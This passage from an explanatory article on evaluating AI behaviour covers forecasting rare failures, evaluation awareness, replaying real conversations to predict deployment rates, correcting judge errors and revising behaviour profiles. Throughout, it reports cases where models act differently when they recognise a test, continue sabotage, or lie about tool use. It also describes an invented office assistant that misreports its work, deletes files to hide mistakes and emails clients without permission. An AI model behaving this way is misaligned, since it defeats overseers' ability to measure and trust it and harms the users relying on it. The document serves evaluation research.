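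Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) report a less favourable result in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the Gumbel forecast to real user messages that a dataset had marked as toxic, and predicted the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages for another 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

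They trace the error to three causes. The first is random variation in the highest scores, which usually makes the forecast too high, given the way Jones and colleagues fit the line. This may be why the original forecasts were more often too high than too low. The second is curvature in the tail, where the scores don't follow a straight line, and it can push the forecast in either direction. The third is a rare kind of query missing from the evaluation, which makes the forecast too low.

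The hardest error to correct occurs when an evaluation lacks a kind of query that appears in use. If one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that works well on the model, an evaluation of 1,000 queries will miss the trick 90% of the time, while 100,000 queries in use will contain it about ten times. The scores of ordinary queries may carry no information about the trick, in which case fitting a better curve to them won't help. An evaluation can miss the trick even when its queries come from the same source as those in use. Jones and colleagues' queries for each substance all came from one model and one prompt, so they were probably more alike than real messages are.

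Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by fine-tuning it until its worst failures fall close to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the highest probability of a leak. They tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on kinds of query covered in training, so the forecast could still fail on a new kind of attack.

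### Keeping track of probability during a search

Some methods search for extreme behaviour and calculate its probability at the same time. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this for wasteful behaviour, such as extremely long or repetitive responses. They define a distribution of prompts by turning random numbers into strings of word pieces from another model's vocabulary. They draw a set of prompts, keep the fraction that produce the most extreme responses, generate variations of those prompts that produce responses at least as extreme, and repeat.

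Each round keeps a known fraction of the responses, so these fractions can be multiplied to estimate a rare outcome's probability. If three rounds each keep the top 10%, and 20% of the final set reaches the target length, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The method needs only the model's responses, and in some cases 200 were enough.

The result applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts. These prompts were made of random word pieces, which few users type, and the estimates changed substantially when the researchers took the vocabulary from a different model. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

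### Reporting searches and samples together

A search can miss behaviour because nobody thought of the right scenario, the auditor could not simulate it convincingly, or the judge overlooked the behaviour. As Jones and colleagues note, a search can also find behaviour that depends on conditions too unusual to arise in use. A representative sample, such as a replay of real conversations, avoids that problem but will usually contain no examples of very rare behaviour. The sample also comes from past users, who may not resemble future ones.

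The evaluator can connect the two by counting how often the dangerous situation arises in ordinary use, which is much easier than waiting for the assistant to misbehave in it. These are invented results for a third company:

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the assistant delete a file to hide a mistake? | 50 new runs of a scenario found by search | Yes, in 20 of 50 runs |
| How often does that situation arise? | 10,000 real jobs chosen at random | 3 jobs (95% interval: 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000) |
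| How often would it lead to a deleted file? | The two rates multiplied | About 120 per million jobs (25 to 350 if the 40% is exact) |
| How often does the assistant delete files for this reason in any situation? | 3,000 independent test jobs resembling real use | None seen (95% upper limit: about 1,000 per million) |

The estimate of 120 per million covers only the situation that the search found, so the total could be higher. The last row covers other situations too, but its limit is loose. Pooling the test runs would give 20 deletions in 3,050, or 0.7%, but that figure depends on how many runs of each kind she did. If she adds a Gumbel forecast, it should have its own row stating the number of queries tested, the number forecast and where the test queries came from.

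## How well do test results predict behaviour in use?

The office assistant misreported its work in 10% of the invented jobs, and the company now wants to know how often it will do so for customers. Customers will bring different jobs, in a mix the evaluator did not choose, and the assistant can complete most of them. The assistant may also recognise the invented jobs as a test (researchers call this evaluation awareness) and behave differently because of it.

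Choosing a realistic mix of jobs closes only the first of these gaps. Suppose the assistant recognises half of the test jobs as tests and misreports in 4% of them, but misreports in 16% of the jobs it takes to be real. Its misreporting rate in the test is therefore 10%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of similar jobs in use, it will misreport in 15.4% of them (0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 16%). The evaluator can't do this calculation from her transcripts, because they don't reliably show which jobs the assistant recognised as tests. Jobs that look like tests may also differ from the others in ways that affect misreporting directly.

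### Stated and unstated awareness

Reasoning models sometimes remark in their reasoning that a request looks like a test. Developers use a judge to count these remarks and publish the rates in system cards. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made such remarks 10–15% of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's reporting in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

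A fall in how often models mention being evaluated is harder to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on their own would have suggested that awareness had declined. The answers to the direct question don't establish whether Opus 4.6 was more aware during the task, since being asked may have prompted it to notice something it had missed while working.

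The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether recent models would continue a sabotage attempt that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview continued in 7% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. In the same report, the institute warns that models are increasingly aware of being evaluated, so Opus 4.7's result could reflect a lower tendency to sabotage, better recognition of the test, or both.

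### Does awareness change what a model does?

Comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't is a weak way to find out whether such remarks affect its answers, because a suspicious-looking prompt may cause both the remark and more caution. Researchers have therefore inserted and deleted the remarks themselves. One experiment covered eight open reasoning models and four sets of 500 questions on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. A sentence about being evaluated, inserted a third of the way into the reasoning, had almost no effect on the answers, and removing naturally occurring remarks had at most a small effect.

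Sentences inserted at the start had more influence, shifting political answers 11.3 percentage points towards a non-committal response. This suggests that the answer was often determined before the models mentioned the test. However, the models rarely gave unsafe answers, so awareness of the test could do little to make their answers safer. Some individual models also had large shifts that don't appear in the averages.

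Other work has found a stronger connection. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* describes research by the interpretability company Goodfire and UK AISI, which found that newer open models state their awareness more often and that this inflates measured safety. The disagreement may come partly from treating all awareness alike. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from remarks about the user testing the model's boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it made the first kind of remark than when it made the second. If the two kinds of awareness push answers in opposite directions, an average over both could show no effect.

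Another approach, steering, changes a model's internal activations. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a steering experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. Anthropic suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, many of which related to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of them made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along a direction that separates test prompts from deployment prompts, which changed its behaviour on three tasks. Steering along random directions of matching size reproduced none of these effects, so the effects did not come from merely disturbing the model.

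Steering results are still ambiguous because the direction that represents "this is a test" may overlap with one that makes the model refuse. Suppressing the first could reduce refusals even if awareness had no effect on them. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tried to separate the two effects. They identified the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning, then held them at their average level for ordinary sentences. Doing this to 5,000 neurons cut the rate of stated awareness to at most 1.4%, from a range of 12.6% to 51.8% across models and benchmarks.

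One of the models, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests. To see why, the researchers compared three conditions:

- A: no intervention
- B: the full intervention
- C: the same intervention, but with the part of each layer's output that lies along the refusal direction left unchanged.

The difference in refusals between B and C measures the direct effect on refusal. The remaining change, between A and C, can be split by whether the original run mentioned a test. The direct effect explained 48–57% of the fall in refusals. Removing the remarks about a test explained 4–10%, with an interval that included zero. The other 39–47% occurred in runs that never mentioned a test, so it could come from unstated awareness of being tested or some other internal change.

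Holding 30,000 neurons at their average level also lowered refusals on a fixed set of questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention. Refusals fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. I would therefore treat the behavioural changes in earlier steering experiments as upper estimates of the effect of awareness. But Feng and colleagues' decomposition covers only refusals by one model, and an intervention might affect deception or sabotage differently.

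### Looking for awareness that a model does not state

Researchers can show that unstated awareness of tests is possible by training a model to have it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use Python type hints, which are optional labels in code, more often in tests than in deployment. They regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. A gap in the use of type hints remained, at 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in another. This shows that a model can still behave differently in tests after such mentions are removed, but not how common this is in ordinary models, since these were trained to do so.

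Heidari and colleagues looked for awareness of testing in models' activations using a linear probe, a simple classifier. In all six open models they studied, the probe separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But its score hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and for four of the six models a random direction in the activations did at least as well as the probe.

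The mismatch could mean that the models often recognise tests without saying so. It could also mean that the probe detects features typical of test prompts, such as the format of a question, whether or not the model infers from them that it is being tested. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know, for each prompt, whether the model recognised it as a test.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such a record. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on fictional documents about a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it not to discuss tests or the sign in its reasoning. When the system prompt identified the model as a member of this family, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Telling it explicitly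 that it was being evaluated raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, which is some evidence that the sign tracks the idea of evaluation.

The researchers then applied ten linear probes and two other families of detection methods to the model's activations. Without information about the sign's meaning, none of these methods reliably predicted when it would appear. The sign may not perfectly record what the model recognised, but the setting was otherwise fairly easy because the model relied on conspicuous cues. Evaluators therefore can't yet use a probe to certify that a particular run was free of evaluation awareness.

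She can make her tests harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in agent scenarios depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. For the office test, this suggests giving each impossible spreadsheet job an ordinary purpose before adding more realistic-looking folders and emails. The paper also found that removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models.

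### Replaying real conversations

Instead of imitating real requests, a developer can reuse them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
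2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any important ones to the list, freeze the judge's instructions for each behaviour, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same judges to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study covered four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, including hateful content, invented facts and lying about tool use.

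Replayed conversations looked much less like tests than traditional evaluations did. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of the model's work and classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests. GPT-5.2's own reasoning described the setting as an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of runs across 15 tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of unapproved aims).

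The 26.8% comes mostly from one test, about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.7%. In eight of the other 14 tests, GPT-5.2 never stated any awareness of being tested, although its copy classified almost every transcript as an evaluation. The copy was asked to look for signs of a test, so it may have detected signs that GPT-5.2 did not consider while working. Even so, a zero rate of stated awareness is weak evidence that a test is unrecognisable.

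### How the forecasts compared with real use

The researchers registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They later made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore could not have adjusted the revised forecasts to fit the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

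These are six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 rate serves as a simple alternative forecast, which assumes that nothing will change:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4 rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
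| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecasts were closer than an assumption of no change for the first three behaviours, but further off for the last three. It did well at forecasting lying about tools, even though the rate more than tripled. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

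OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the simulation's forecasts across all the releases. The assumption of no change has about the same median error on the published GPT-5.4 rates. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, pooled over three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change. These correlations are high mostly because some behaviours are a hundred times more common than others in every release.

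### The preregistered comparison

The team had planned to score each forecast by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the forecast made the observed result more probable. If a behaviour occurs in a share θ of replies and the forecast was p, the score per reply is

−[θ ln p + (1 − θ) ln(1 − p)]

If a rare behaviour has a true rate of θ, a forecast of p adds a penalty of about θ(x − 1 − ln x) to the best possible score, where x is p/θ. Forecasting half the true rate therefore adds about 0.19θ. Because the penalty for that mistake is proportional to θ, it is 100 times as large for a behaviour that occurs 300 times in 100,000 replies as for one that occurs three times.

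On this measure, the simulation did better than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. The researchers tested the average difference by flipping the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination, and about 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.66). The study therefore did not support its main hypothesis.

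The weighting affected this result. The large gain on lying about tools and the large loss on fabricated facts almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining loss. The forecast for fabricated facts was only about 2.5 times too low, but the measure penalised it more than the 21-fold error because the behaviour was so common. Someone who cares equally about proportional errors in all categories might choose another measure, but changing it after seeing the results would weaken the test.

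Williams and colleagues also made two corrections that affected the results. In the April registration, they had recorded the GPT-5.2 rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than it was. With that mistake, the p-value was 0.20. They also fixed an error that had weakened their other baseline, which used difficult prompts from past conversations in which models had misbehaved. After the second correction, the simulation had the better score for six of nine behaviours, with p = 0.047. They do not treat this as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

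### Predicting which way a rate will move

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than the difficult prompts did. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and had a forecast from the difficult prompts. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these, and the difficult prompts did so for seven.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, for which the tests found no failures in either the old or the new model. The researchers counted these ties as wrong. This is reasonable if a developer needs a prediction, but the two methods made opposite predictions in only two of the 13 cases. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

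For GPT-5.4, the simulation also estimated rates better than assuming no change did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but selecting them favours the simulation, because assuming no change is always off by at least a factor of 1.5 for those behaviours. Before release, the developer doesn't know which behaviours will change that much. A predicted jump is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a predicted small change adds little to the rate already observed.

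Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found in retrospect that the audit for unlisted behaviour would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is the audit's only success, and one fairly common behaviour isn't enough to tell how many others the method would miss.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people start conversations differently with the new model. After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by taking the openings of users' conversations with it and replaying them through the simulation.

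Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in use. The simulation gives a rate of 12 with GPT-5.4's own openings and 18 with the older GPT-5.2 openings. GPT-5.4's own openings are the right ones, so the simulated environment must be what makes the first rate 2.5 times too low. The older openings raise the rate by a factor of 1.5, which partly offsets that error and leaves the forecast of 18 only 1.67 times too low. A forecast can therefore be fairly accurate because its errors partly cancel, and fixing only one of them can make the next forecast worse.

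For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that its software generated replies differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. The accuracy of forecasts for later models will show whether the fix works.

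For the typical behaviour, the rate in use varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Some of this variation may come from updates to the system prompt rather than changes in what users asked. A developer that reports "the rate in use" should therefore state the period it covers.

The check after release also has a limit, because the same judge scores both the forecast and the outcome. If the judge misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the forecast can match the outcome perfectly even though both are half the true rate. Even when a forecast succeeds, the judge still needs to be checked against verdicts known to be correct.

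### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's recent conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to share their chats in exchange for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. They were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

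Outsiders usually can't read a commercial model's full reasoning. Withholding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant. A public replay can therefore show roughly which problems are common, but it is too imprecise to verify a claim that a rate has fallen by a third. It also lets an evaluator test models from several developers on the same conversations.

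Donnelly and colleagues note that real conversations can also look like evaluations, because WildChat includes many attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In their study, 9.5% of the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B's WildChat replies included a statement that someone intended to evaluate it. An outsider who uses WildChat should therefore measure evaluation awareness in the replayed conversations instead of assuming it is absent.

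No independent group appears to have replicated OpenAI's comparison with real use. Outsiders can replay the conversations, but they need the developer's data to compare the results with real use. WildChat may also predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models unusually well, because its conversations were with earlier OpenAI models. Other developers could test this by publishing forecasts from WildChat alongside the rates they later observe.

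A company that uses a model can also replay its own records. This would be useful for the office assistant, since OpenAI's study excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' products and conversations with attached files. The evaluator could sample 5,000 recent jobs, have the new version write the next reply in each, and record a forecast such as "between 2 and 6 false reports per 1,000 jobs". A month after the update, she could check the forecast using the same judge. A result outside the range would be evidence against her profile that rerunning the original 12 scenarios could not provide.

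### New uses, long tasks and rare acts

Replay keeps the earlier part of each conversation fixed, including the old model's replies. If the new model would have asked a question at the start or led the user towards a different plan, replay misses everything that would have followed. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, which suggests that this limitation matters little in ordinary chats when the old and new models are similar. It could matter more when the new model can do things its predecessor could not. Users may then bring requests that appear nowhere in the old records, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work.

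Long autonomous tasks are harder to test because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files, websites and earlier actions. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator a copy of the code from the time of each session, the original session record, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

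As a test, a third model was shown the real and simulated versions of the last part of a session and asked to identify the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time before these additions and 49.5% afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence of realism for sessions that resemble the originals. The original record helps less when the new model departs from it, and those departures may be the behaviour of most interest in an agent that works alone for hours.

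Like any representative sample, replayed conversations will usually miss very rare acts. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so studying rarer acts still requires a targeted search or tail extrapolation. If a severe act requires an opportunity that no past user has given a model, replaying more past conversations will not produce it.

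## How should counter-evidence change a profile?

The evaluator's profile of the office assistant also includes the claim that the assistant never emails a client without permission. To check this, she runs 100 different jobs, once each, in which the assistant could send such an email, and in one of them it does. If the email is genuine, it refutes "never". But one such job in 100 is about what we would expect if the claim were "in roughly 1% of jobs", and the email doesn't count against "never when its instructions forbid it" if the instructions for that job didn't mention clients.

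### Weighing one sighting

Bayes' rule shows how far a sighting should move a claim about a rate. Suppose the true rate is either 0.1% or 2%, and the evaluator starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the lower one. She therefore gives the higher rate a probability of 5%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, and

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

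If the rate is 2%, the probability of exactly one sighting in 100 runs is 100 × 0.02 × 0.98^99, or 27%. If the rate is 0.1%, it is 9%. The likelihood ratio is about 3, so the probability of the higher rate rises from 5% (odds of 1/19) to about 14% (odds of 3/19).

On its own, the run with the email is 20 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower rate. Each of the 99 clean runs slightly favours the lower rate, and together they reduce the ratio from 20 to 3. An evaluator who considered only the email run would give the higher rate a 51% probability.

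| Sightings in 100 runs | Likelihood ratio (2% over 0.1%) | Probability that the rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 14% |
| 2 | 61 | 76% |
| 3 | about 1,240 | 98% |

A colleague who started with even odds would reach 75% after one sighting. The evaluator should therefore publish the likelihood ratio as well as her conclusion, so that readers can apply it to their own starting odds.

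### When the judge may be wrong

So far the calculation has assumed that the assistant really sent the email. But a judge with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags an average of one run in 100 when the assistant never sends it. The chance of at least one false flag in 100 such runs is 63%, so an unchecked flag doesn't refute the claim that the assistant never sends the email.

A single flag in 100 runs may not favour the higher rate. Suppose the judge catches 90% of real cases. It would flag about 1.1% of runs if the true rate is 0.1%, and 2.8% if the true rate is 2%. The probability of exactly one flag in 100 runs is 37% at the lower rate and 17% at the higher rate. The probability of the higher rate therefore falls from 5% to about 2.4%. If the evaluator reads the flagged transcript and finds a genuine email, the probability rises to 16%. If she finds that the judge made a mistake, it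 falls to just under 1%.

For larger counts, she can correct the flagged share with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model judges. If θ is the true rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false-positive rate, the judge flags a share p = sθ + f(1 − θ) of runs. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f)/(s − f)

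In the original office test, the judge flagged 10% of runs for misreporting. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the corrected rate is 10.1%, so the judge's errors barely change the estimate. They matter much more when the behaviour is rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 11 flags in 12 would be false.

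Judges can also miss most of what they should catch. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with a sensitivity of about 20% on conversations with agents that carry out transactions for customers. If the office judge's sensitivity were that low, a flagged share of 10% would imply a true rate of about 47%. The paper argues that, without independent human labels, a judge's 0% rate sets no upper limit on the true rate. This is right when nobody knows the judge's sensitivity to the behaviour in question. But if the evaluator knew that the sensitivity was 20% and that the judge made no false flags, zero flags in 60 independent runs would give an upper limit of about 24%, compared with 4.9% for a perfect judge.

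The correction needs good estimates of the judge's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. With a sensitivity of 20%, each one-point rise in the percentage of responses flagged raises the corrected rate by more than five points. The paper also notes that reusing the error rates for another tested model assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both models. Anand's work on judges gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

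The estimated error rates are uncertain too. If the judge wrongly flagged one of 100 transcripts known to be clean, its false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) accounted for this kind of uncertainty in a comparison of two test conditions, the interval for the difference included zero. In another of its comparisons, changing seven of the 600 labels would have removed the difference.

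### A result that neither rate can explain

The evaluator confirms that the email was genuine, then runs the same scenario another 100 times. The assistant emails the client without permission in 60 of those runs.

If she applies Bayes' rule to her two rates again, the likelihood ratio in favour of 2% is about 5 × 10^77, so she would become practically certain that the rate is 2%. This is absurd, because a fixed rate of 2% would produce 60 sightings in 100 runs with a probability of about 7 × 10^−75. Bayes' rule only divides belief among the hypotheses on the list, so when all of them make the result extremely improbable, the evaluator needs to add others.

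She could add the hypothesis that this scenario has its own rate, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. That hypothesis gives each of the 101 possible counts the same probability, about 1%. This is so much higher than 7 × 10^−75 that she should now favour the new hypothesis even if she had thought it a million times less plausible beforehand. But because it spreads its probability over every count, it does worse when the result is close to what the fixed rate predicts. If the assistant had sent the email in only one of the 100 repeats, the fixed rate of 2% would have given that result a probability of 27%, compared with about 1% under the new hypothesis.

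The 60 sightings rule out the behaviour being equally likely in every job, but either original rate could still be the correct average across jobs. If the assistant behaves this way only in situations like this one, the average is 2% if such situations make up one job in 30, and 0.1% if they make up one in 600.

### Five kinds of revision

| Revision | Evidence that favours it |
|---|---|
| Correct the record | The log shows that the email was only a draft, or that a fault in the scaffold sent it |
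| Change the rate | New runs across many scenarios show more or fewer cases than expected, with no visible pattern |
| Split the profile by context | The behaviour recurs in new scenarios that share some feature and stays rare in scenarios without it |
| Distrust the instrument | The judge fails on transcripts with known verdicts, or another judge or instrument gives a different result |
| Replace the explanation | The counts are correct, but a prediction that follows from the explanation fails |

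A scoring error may affect only one observation, but a faulty instrument casts doubt on every result that depended on it. If the judge mistook one draft for a sent email, the evaluator can fix that entry. But if it always treats drafts as sent, she has to rescore all the transcripts, including any that supported the profile.

The 60 sightings favour a split, but one scenario isn't enough to describe it. The evaluator could protect any claim by adding "except in the scenario where it failed", but she would learn nothing about the next job. A split is useful if it's based on a feature she can look for in advance, such as a close deadline, and lets her predict what the assistant will do in scenarios she hasn't run. Until she finds such a feature, she should list this scenario as an unexplained exception.

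An evaluator may explain the runs in which an assistant did not email clients by saying that it respects limits on its authority. If that is right, adding "do not contact clients" to the system prompt should stop the emails. If the assistant still sends them in 55 of 100 runs, the result is strong evidence against that explanation, but the rates already in the profile may still be accurate. Evaluators should therefore record explanations separately from rates.

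### Choosing the next test

Suppose the troublesome scenario has two unusual features. A deadline is an hour away, and a note in the client's file mentions that the client expects an update today. The assistant may overstep under time pressure, it may treat notes in files as instructions, or it may need both. Each explanation predicts how often it will send the email when the evaluator removes one feature or both:

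| Version of the scenario | Deadline is the cause | Note is the cause | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline and note | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Note only | 2% | 60% | 2% |
| Deadline only | 60% | 2% | 2% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Another thousand runs of the original would not separate these explanations, since all three predict the same rate. The best test is one on which they disagree most. To compare tests, let p be the probability of the behaviour according to the true explanation, and q its probability according to a rival. Each run multiplies the odds between them by p/q if the behaviour occurs and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the average evidence per run is

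p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For the version with only the note, the log likelihood ratio favouring the true cause grows by an average of 0.81 per run if that cause is the deadline and 1.68 if it is the note. A likelihood ratio of 100 needs a total of ln 100, or 4.6, so about six runs would typically be enough if the deadline is the cause and about three if the note is.

She could instead make the deadline even tighter. If the deadline explanation then predicted a rate of 75% and the other still predicted 60%, the average evidence would be only about 0.05 per run, so she would need around 90 runs to learn as much.

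The deadline explanation and the one that needs both features predict the same result in the version with only the note, so she should also run the version with only the deadline. If the assistant rarely sends the email in either version, both features seem to be needed. If it often sends the email in both, either feature is enough, a possibility missing from the table. She should write down the predictions before the runs, because an explanation she adjusts after each result will fit all of them. If she suspects the judge is wrong, she can check the assistant's sent mail.

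### When the decisive test is out of reach

Some situations are too dangerous or too expensive to stage, so evaluators have to predict how a model would behave in them from how it behaves elsewhere. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much observed behaviour can establish about an agent that acts on a world model, an internal account of what causes what.

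Their simplest example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment succeeds and what the patients' blood pressure is, and it aims for the highest success rate. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues write down two world models that agree on everything observed so far but disagree about these new patients:

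| Patients | Success with A | Success with B | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both world models | 40% | 60% | B |
| Blood pressure fixed, first world model | 20% | 80% | B |
| Blood pressure fixed, second world model | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer can't tell which world model guides the system by watching it treat the original patients, however many they watch it treat, and so can't predict which treatment it would choose for the new ones.

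The record still narrows the possibilities. In this example, 40% of the original patients already have the blood pressure that the second drug would produce, so the drug changes nothing for them. B succeeds in all of these patients and A in half, so they contribute 20 percentage points to B's lead across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at that blood pressure, so they could add up to 60 points to B's lead or take up to 60 away. B's lead in the system's world model must be between −40 and +80 points, whereas without any observations it could be from −100 to +100.

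If 80% of the original patients already had that blood pressure and they gave B a lead of 30 points, the range would be 10 to 50, so the system would choose B under every world model that fits the record. The prediction is secure when the known lead is larger than the unobserved share of cases.

These limits assume that the system behaves as though it has a consistent causal world model and picks the action with the best expected outcome. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the original setting, and that the observer knows its goal and has seen it take every action there. Relaxing these assumptions widens the range. If the system's beliefs can differ from the observed probabilities by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the lower limit for B's lead drops from −40 to about −55 points. If the system pursues its own idea of health, which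 matches the measured outcome in at least 90% of successes, the limit drops to −64. If the system's goal has no known connection to the measured outcome, the record is consistent with any lead for B.

The circular choices that Chawla and colleagues found suggest that current language models don't clearly meet the first assumption, so an evaluator can't calculate limits like these for the office assistant. The example still shows why a long, clean record may not establish what a system would do after one change. Prediction can still work in practice despite underdetermination. Smolin and Wilder could often predict capable models' decisions in kinds of cases they hadn't used to fit their method.

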